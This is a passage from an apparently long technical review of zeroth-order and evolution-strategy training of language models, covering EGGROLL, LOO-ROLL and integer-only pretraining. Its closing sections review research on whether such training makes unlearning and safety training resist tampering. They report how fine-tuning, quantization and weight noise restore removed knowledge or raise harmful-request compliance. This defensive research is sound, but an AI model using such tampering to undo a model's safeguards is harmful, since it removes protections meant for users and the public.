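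Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made the noise itself cheaper. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for an $m\times n$ weight matrix from two thin matrices:

$$E=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}AB^{\top}$$

$A$ has $m$ rows and $B$ has $n$ rows, and both have only $r$ columns. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, ordinary noise contains 16,777,216 random numbers. With $r=1$, EGGROLL needs 4,096 each for $A$ and $B$, or 8,192 in total, 2,048 times fewer.

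The program never has to build the full noise matrix. Suppose $A=(1,2)$, $B=(3,-1)$ and the layer's input is $(2,1)$. Multiplying the input by $B$ and adding gives $3\times2-1\times1=5$, and multiplying $A$ by 5 gives $(5,10)$. The full matrix, with rows $(3,-1)$ and $(6,-2)$, gives the same result. Each copy therefore uses the shared weights and adds a small correction of its own:

$$(W+\sigma E)x=Wx+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}A(B^{\top}x)$$

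EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES for models with billions of weights and large populations. It reached up to 91% of the speed at which the same hardware ran the unperturbed model on a large batch.

LoRA also uses thin matrices, but it limits the total change to a low rank. EGGROLL adds together noise from many copies, and the noise from each copy points in a different direction, so with $r=1$ and at least 4,096 copies, the update to a 4,096 × 4,096 layer can have full rank.

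Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models that need a fixed amount of memory however long the text is, which leaves room for many copies. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO in the same time on one graphics card. The choice of model favoured EGGROLL, which could generate 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO could generate only 64. On Qwen models, which use the more common Transformer design, the two performed similarly.

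They also trained a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 13% to 30%. They could not run GRPO on this model because the Adam optimizer needed too much memory.

### Sampling error and a cheaper estimator

Thin noise can point in fewer directions than ordinary noise, which might make the update less accurate. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the effect for a loss that is nearly linear over the size of the perturbation. With $N$ directions, the average squared error of the estimated gradient, divided by the squared length of the true gradient, is

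$$\frac1N\left[mn+1+\frac{2(m+n+1)}{r}\right]$$

Ordinary Gaussian noise gives $mn+1$ in the brackets, and the last term is the extra error from thin noise. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer with $r=1$, the extra term is 16,386, or 0.098% of the 16,777,217 for ordinary noise. Thin noise has almost the same error as ordinary noise, but that error is already huge.

Low-rank noise can also bias the average update when the loss is strongly curved. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a small function with a maximum that rank-one EGGROLL moves away from, while the rank-two version approaches it. They did not see this problem in their language model experiments. Raising the rank from one to eight gave no consistent improvement and made each update 12% to 25% slower.

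The size of the noise mattered much more. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.001 to 0.004 reduced the average score by 70% to 100% on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. This result suggests that the usable range can be narrow, although Qiu and colleagues had described ES as relatively insensitive to its settings because the same settings worked for all their models.

The released version of EGGROLL tests each direction twice, once with the noise added and once with it subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi also made a version, LOO-ROLL, that tests each direction once and compares the score with the average score of the other copies. If three copies score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the baseline for the third is 0.3, the average of the first two, and its difference from that baseline is 0.3. With the same total number of evaluations, LOO-ROLL can test twice as many directions, which roughly halved the squared error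 of the estimate.

This made little difference to accuracy when both methods used the same number of evaluations. LOO-ROLL improved accuracy when it used the savings to make more updates in the same time. In roughly 29 hours on two graphics cards, a 14-billion-weight model trained on mathematics problems received about 523 updates with LOO-ROLL and 200 with EGGROLL. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, was 52.8% with LOO-ROLL and 44.7% with EGGROLL. At equal time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better in 11 of 14 settings and EGGROLL in none. Nine of the 11 improvements remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

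### Pretraining an integer-only language model

Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to pretrain a small language model from random weights, rather than fine-tune one that already works. The model, called EGG, is a recurrent network with six layers of width 256. It uses only 8-bit integers, which can take 256 values, and its only non-linearity comes from clipping results that fall outside that integer range. Backpropagation is difficult in such a model because the weights can't change by tiny amounts.

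EGG learned to predict text one character at a time. With 1,048,576 copies per update, it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte on new text. A Transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by backpropagation, reached 3.58. Lower is better, and both results are poor by the standards of modern language models. With only two copies per update, similar to MeZO's two evaluations per step, EGG did much worse.

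The comparison shows that ES can use extra computation to learn more from limited data. Both methods processed batches of 16 text sequences, but EGGROLL used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison does not show that ES trains better than backpropagation. Besides the difference in computation, the two models had different designs and number formats, and the Transformer was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, its usual optimizer.

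A Transformer of this size has roughly five million weights, not counting those that represent the characters. If EGG is about as large, its biggest population had one copy for every 4.5 weights. At that ratio, a seven-billion-weight model would need about 1.6 billion copies per update. A larger model might not need the same ratio, but no experiment at that scale shows how many copies would be enough.

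ES has had trouble even with smaller networks trained from scratch. In *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, Patankar and Gowda (2026) trained a network with about 150,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits. Its units send all-or-nothing pulses, so exact gradients are useless. EGGROLL reached 79.2% accuracy, while backpropagation with an approximate gradient for the pulses reached 94.0%. Accuracy collapsed in some runs with other ranks, and one ended at 58.4%. Patankar and Gowda attribute the gap partly to the limit of 100 updates, the most they could run.

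### What parallel hardware offsets

The copies in a population do not depend on one another, so different machines can test them at the same time. Machines that share a training job using backpropagation normally have to combine gradients with one entry per weight. For a seven-billion-weight model, one gradient takes 14 GB at two bytes per entry. With ES, as with MeZO, machines that know one another's seeds need to exchange only single numbers. The scores for 30 copies take 120 bytes at four bytes each.

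Each machine then has to regenerate all the noise, which takes time. With ordinary noise, every machine must generate 210 billion random numbers per update for 30 copies of a seven-billion-weight model. EGGROLL cuts this number by a factor of about 2,000 for layers of width 4,096.

Forward-only methods also suit models that are too large for one machine. Engineers can split such a model by layers and pass each batch from machine to machine. With backpropagation, some machines sit idle waiting for results from the backward pass. Liu and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that a forward-only method could keep almost all the machines busy and could use existing software for running models quickly.

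Parallel hardware shortens training but does not reduce the total number of forward passes. Someone with only a few GPUs has to test the copies a few at a time. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this as a central obstacle, because standard ES often takes many GPU-hours, which means long training times on limited hardware.

Adding machines also does not remove the need for data. Giving all the copies the same batch of questions makes their scores easier to compare, but if the batch is small, the update can favour changes that help only on those questions.

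### Whether the limits are fundamental

Liu and colleagues describe ZO optimization as "underexplored, not underpowered". They accept that noisy estimates and large numbers of queries are obstacles, but they blame the usual practice of searching over all the weights without using the problem's structure. They recommend searching in subspaces, designing software around forward passes and testing methods without prompts that make the task easier. More speculatively, they suggest training a generative model to remove noise from gradient estimates.

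The opposing argument rests on the dependence on dimension described earlier. With $n$ random directions and $m$ training examples, the variance of the estimate is of order $d/(mn)$, so to keep the same precision, the number of evaluations $mn$ must grow in proportion to the number of weights $d$. Exchanging seeds instead of gradients makes each evaluation easier to share among machines, but doesn't change how many the method needs. The lower bounds also imply that no algorithm can avoid this dependence for every function.

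Because a randomly chosen subspace usually misses most of the gradient, the proposal by Liu and colleagues depends on finding good subspaces cheaply.

The evidence from fine-tuning contradicts the strongest form of the pessimistic view, that the number of weights determines how many copies of the model the search needs. Qiu and colleagues searched over all the weights with ordinary random noise and succeeded with 30 copies. Ba and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer copies. Reducing the population from 64 to 16 lowered the training score by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, but by only 0.003 for one with three billion.

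These successes all started from pretrained models, whose loss is probably flat in most directions. The sceptics have the stronger case on training from random weights, since even a model as small as EGG needed a very large population to do well. Liu and colleagues argue that the number of queries a scalable method needs should grow more slowly than the number of weights. The main EGG experiment varied the number of copies but not the model's size, so it does not show whether EGGROLL meets that standard.

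## 2025–2026: gradient-free training as protection against tampering

Researchers usually train a model without gradients because they can't compute them or lack the memory to. Two recent papers suggest another reason, which is that zeroth-order (ZO) training may make a model harder to tamper with afterwards.

The papers deal with unlearning and safety training. Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as the text of a copyrighted book, without retraining from scratch. Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Both usually change the weights only slightly, and later changes to the weights can undo their effects.

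People sometimes fine-tune an open-weight model deliberately to bring removed knowledge back, which researchers call relearning. Fine-tuning can also bring it back by accident. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made image classifiers unlearn some of their training examples, which lowered accuracy on those examples to about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the other examples raised accuracy on the removed ones to nearly 100%. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a classifier that had never seen the removed examples, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept information about them.

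Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, can have the same effect. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods that also try to keep the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The likely cause is rounding. If the rounding step is 0.1 and unlearning lowers a weight from 0.32 to 0.29, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation for changes smaller than half a step. Quantization to 8 bits, with steps a sixteenth as large, restored little of the knowledge.

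Tampering changes a model's weights, while adversarial examples change only its input. The certified defences described earlier add noise to images, so their guarantees don't cover changes to the weights.

### Unlearning with different optimizers

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, rank optimizers by how much information about the loss they use, which they call the optimizer's grade. Second-order methods use curvature as well as gradients and have the highest grade. Adam comes next, followed by methods that compress the gradient, for example by keeping only the sign of each entry. ZO methods have the lowest grade. All of them can solve the same unlearning problem:

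$$\min_\theta\ \ell_f(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model becomes less able to reproduce the unwanted material. The retain loss $\ell_r$ measures errors on material the model should keep, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. Lang and colleagues used three unlearning methods with different forget losses. GradDiff reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss, NPO treats the unwanted text as examples of bad answers, and RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the topic.

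The main tests used models with seven billion weights, fine-tuned on the Harry Potter novels or on BBC news articles. The table gives results for NPO on the novels, before and after 4-bit quantization. Verbatim recall measures how closely the model's continuations of passages from the novels match the original text, and the other scores measure how well it answers questions.

| Optimizer | Verbatim recall | Knowledge of the novels | Knowledge to keep |
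|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Adam | 0 → 48.5 | 0 → 34.8 | 53.7 → 51.0 |
| Adam, signs only | 0 → 30.7 | 0 → 25.8 | 35.9 → 52.5 |
| Gradient descent, signs only | 0 → 15.6 | 0 → 20.6 | 44.5 → 42.0 |
| Exact gradients at randomly perturbed weights | 0 → 34.5 | 0 → 23.4 | 54.6 → 49.9 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0 → 30.0 | 0 → 22.5 | 35.2 → 46.0 |
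| ZO | 20.7 → 16.2 | 23.9 → 16.4 | 36.6 → 21.1 |
| Hybrid of Adam and ZO | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 54.8 → 38.5 |

The paper labels the second score in the last two columns only as "with attack". But the original model's scores there match those Zhang and colleagues measured after 4-bit quantization, so these columns also appear to describe quantization.

ZO unlearning removed less at first, but quantization then lowered every score rather than bringing the knowledge back. The ZO model lost 42% of its score on the knowledge it was meant to keep, compared with 25% for the original model, and with GradDiff it lost 59%. Part of ZO unlearning's apparent robustness may therefore be general damage from quantization.

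The ZO model's weaker initial unlearning is a smaller problem than its low score on the knowledge it was meant to keep. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained without the novels still scored 14.3 for verbatim recall and 28.9 for knowledge of them, so unlearning doesn't need to bring these scores to zero. On the knowledge to keep, the ZO model scored only 36.6, compared with 74.5 for the model trained without the novels.

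The hybrid alternates between 20 Adam steps and 20 ZO steps, starting with Adam and always finishing with ZO. Adam does most of the precise unlearning, and the ZO steps are meant to make the result more stable. Switching every 5 or 100 steps made little difference. Giving Adam more steps than ZO reduced robustness, while giving ZO more steps slightly weakened the unlearning.

With both NPO and GradDiff, the hybrid's scores for verbatim recall and knowledge of the novels stayed at zero after quantization. But the NPO version lost much of its general ability. Its score fell from 50.0% to 28.4% on HellaSwag, the test of sensible continuations, and from 37.3% to 23.5% on a set of school science questions. Guessing gives about 25% on each. Adam did little better, at 31.0% and 27.3%, while ZO alone scored 44.7% and 35.5%.

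On the news articles, the hybrid was less reliable. With NPO, quantization only changed the hybrid's verbatim recall from 8.9 to 8.4, while it raised the Adam model's from 0.9 to 34.0. With GradDiff, however, quantization raised the hybrid's verbatim recall from 9.2 to 19.0 and its knowledge of the articles from 25.7 to 40.0.

The ranking was similar after relearning. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on some of the removed text, models unlearned with ZO or the hybrid recovered less than those unlearned with Adam. Lang and colleagues also tested removing hazardous biological knowledge and facts about invented authors. On the biology task, ZO alone did worse than the other optimizers before relearning, but after enough fine-tuning it outperformed even the hybrid.

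### Ten zeroth-order steps after safety training

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, applied a similar idea to safety training. They argue that ordinary training lowers the loss at one setting of the weights without checking what happens nearby, whereas a ZO step always measures the loss at perturbed weights. They define the gap between the two as

$$\text{Rob}_\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_v\big[f(\theta+\rho v)\big]-f(\theta)$$

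where $f$ is the safety loss, $v$ is random Gaussian noise and $\rho$ is its size. At a point where the gradient of $f$ is zero, a small step does not change $f$ much. The average loss nearby may still have a slope, so a step down that slope can narrow the gap. Liu and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small ZO step does this on average. The proof assumes that gradient training has fully converged, which 100 steps do not ensure, and it doesn't show that the improvement is large.

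Zeroth-order (ZO) optimization is too slow to use for all of safety training, so the researchers took 100 gradient steps and then 10 ZO steps. One version adjusted every layer, and another adjusted only the layers where noise or quantization raised the safety loss most.

The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with harmful requests, in per cent. Each figure averages three automatic measures of compliance.

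| Change to the model | Original | After gradient steps | ZO steps, all layers | ZO steps, selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 4-bit weights | 20.7 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 34.7 | 23.8 | 22.3 | 19.1 |
| Noise in the weights | 22.4 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| Noise in the activations | 31.5 | 24.5 | 23.2 | 22.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the gradient steps, and the further gains from ZO were uneven and often small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 300 requests. If that is the size, the fall from 9.0% to 6.7% on one measure with 4-bit weights is a difference of seven requests. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, adjusting all layers lowered average compliance from 9.6% to 8.4% with 4-bit weights, and the results with weight noise were mixed.

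The ZO steps added only 13% to the training time and used about a third as much memory as the gradient steps. Average accuracy on 11 general tasks fell from 67.8% to 66.5% during the gradient steps, and the ZO steps then changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points. With 4-bit weights, the version with selected layers lost another 0.5 percentage points.

The ZO steps did little harm to performance partly because they changed the model so little. In the version that adjusted all layers, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, went from 9.4069 to 9.4067. Under the weight noise in the table, all three compliance rates stayed the same to four decimal places. This makes it hard to attribute the improvement with 4-bit weights to a more stable model. Very small changes can push some weights across a rounding boundary and alter the quantized model unpredictably.

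Tests with other layers fit this suspicion. When Liu and colleagues chose layers using two standard pruning scores instead, average compliance with 4-bit weights rose from 10.3% to 11.1% with one score and 13.9% with the other. They take this as evidence for their own selection method, but adjusting every layer worked better still. They also found that 10 ZO steps led to lower compliance than 10 more gradient steps, so extra training can't be the whole explanation. A comparison with 10 random steps of the same size would be more informative.

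### The flat-region explanation

Both papers propose that ZO training leads to flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. A ZO estimate follows the gradient of a blurred copy of the loss, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, show how blurring penalizes curvature:

$$f_\mu(\theta)\approx f(\theta)+\frac{\mu^2}{2}\,\big(\text{sum of the curvatures of } f \text{ at }\theta\big)$$

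Their example, reduced to two weights $a$ and $b$, has the loss $(ab-1)^2/2$. The loss is zero at both $(1,\,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$, but the curvatures sum to 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second. Adding 0.1 to both weights raises the loss to 0.02 at the first point and 0.52 at the second. Ordinary gradient descent has almost no bias towards either point, while ZO optimization gradually moves towards the flatter one.

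This effect disappears as the smoothing parameter $\mu$ shrinks. At $\mu=0.001$, each unit of curvature adds only 0.0000005 to the blurred loss, so the sum of the curvatures has to be very large to matter. Zhang and colleagues prove that ZO optimization approaches the flattest minimum when the loss is convex and smooth, but their upper bound on the number of steps needed grows as $d^4$. Their proof gives no reason to expect a noticeable effect from 10 steps on a model with eight billion weights.

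Their experiments on language models do not show a special advantage for ZO either. ZO optimization found flatter solutions than gradient descent on simple classifiers with convex losses. But when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, both methods reduced curvature, and in most cases gradient descent ended in a flatter region with lower loss and higher test accuracy.

The unlearning results also help test whether blurring the loss is the main cause of ZO's robustness. Computing exact gradients at randomly perturbed weights also minimizes a blurred loss, but without the large error of a ZO estimate. If blurring were the main cause, the two methods should give similar results when the perturbations are of similar size. With NPO, verbatim recall after quantization was 48.5 for Adam, 34.5 for the exact-gradient method and 16.2 for ZO. Blurring may help, but it doesn't seem to account for the whole difference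 between Adam and ZO.

Sharpness-aware training, or SAM, looks for flat regions more directly:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta)$$

This has the same form as adversarial training, except that $\delta$ changes the weights instead of the input. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. In the NPO test on the novels, SAM resisted quantization better than Adam but less well than ZO or the hybrid. It took 36 minutes, compared with 19 for Adam and 22 for the hybrid. Since SAM is explicitly designed to find flat regions of the loss, its weaker result is further reason to doubt that flatness alone explains the difference.

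### Larger or differently placed weight changes

A simpler explanation is that the ZO and hybrid runs changed the weights more, and larger changes are more likely to survive rounding. In the tests on the novels, Lang and colleagues tried learning rates of up to 0.00005 for these runs and up to 0.00001 for Adam. The ZO and hybrid runs were allowed 1,000 steps, while Adam made one pass through the data. ZO estimates also contain a lot of random error, which moved the weights long distances in the experiments with evolution strategies.

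Gradient-based training can get some of the same benefit from a higher learning rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. With NPO on the novels, this lowered verbatim recall after quantization from 66.0 to 0, matching the hybrid on that measure. The score for knowledge of the novels remained at 24.4.

Siddiqui and colleagues also found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted resistance to relearning. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that distance is an unreliable guide, since random changes can move the weights a long way and make a model look robust only because it no longer works. They propose a score that is high when the changed weights matter more for the material to forget than for the material to keep.

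They compared how well distance and their score predicted recovery after relearning in 30 unlearned models that still worked. The correlation with recovery was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for their score, where −1 would mean that a higher value always went with less recovery. Without the models produced by their own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.74. They did not test ZO unlearning, but it would probably score low because ZO steps spread random changes over all the weights. Well-placed changes are therefore an unlikely explanation for its robustness.

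Lang and colleagues suggest that ZO unlearning reaches a separate basin, or low region of the loss. They tested blends of two unlearned models' weights in different proportions. Scores stayed steady when they blended Adam models with models from methods that use only signs, but not when they blended Adam models with ZO models. This shows that ZO found a different kind of solution, but it doesn't explain why that solution should be more robust. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that other changes to the training procedure also lead unlearning to different basins.

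### Scale, adaptive attackers and replication

Neither ZO paper tested a model with more than eight billion weights. *Aligned but Fragile* also leaves out fine-tuning, which may be the most important test. When *RepSelect* (2026) compared several kinds of tampering on an eight-billion-weight model, none was stronger than fine-tuning on data related to the removed knowledge, whichever unlearning method had been used. Resistance to noise and quantization is useful for people who compress models in good faith, but it is weak evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker.

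*Downgrade to Upgrade* tests fine-tuning, but not by attackers who adapt to ZO unlearning. Adaptive attacks broke several of the image-classifier defences described earlier, so success against a fixed procedure is weak evidence of security. No independent group has replicated the results either. *Aligned but Fragile* comes from a different group, but it studies safety training instead of unlearning and uses a different hybrid. A replication would need to give every optimizer the same chance to use higher learning rates and longer training, and to compare models that are equally useful after unlearning.
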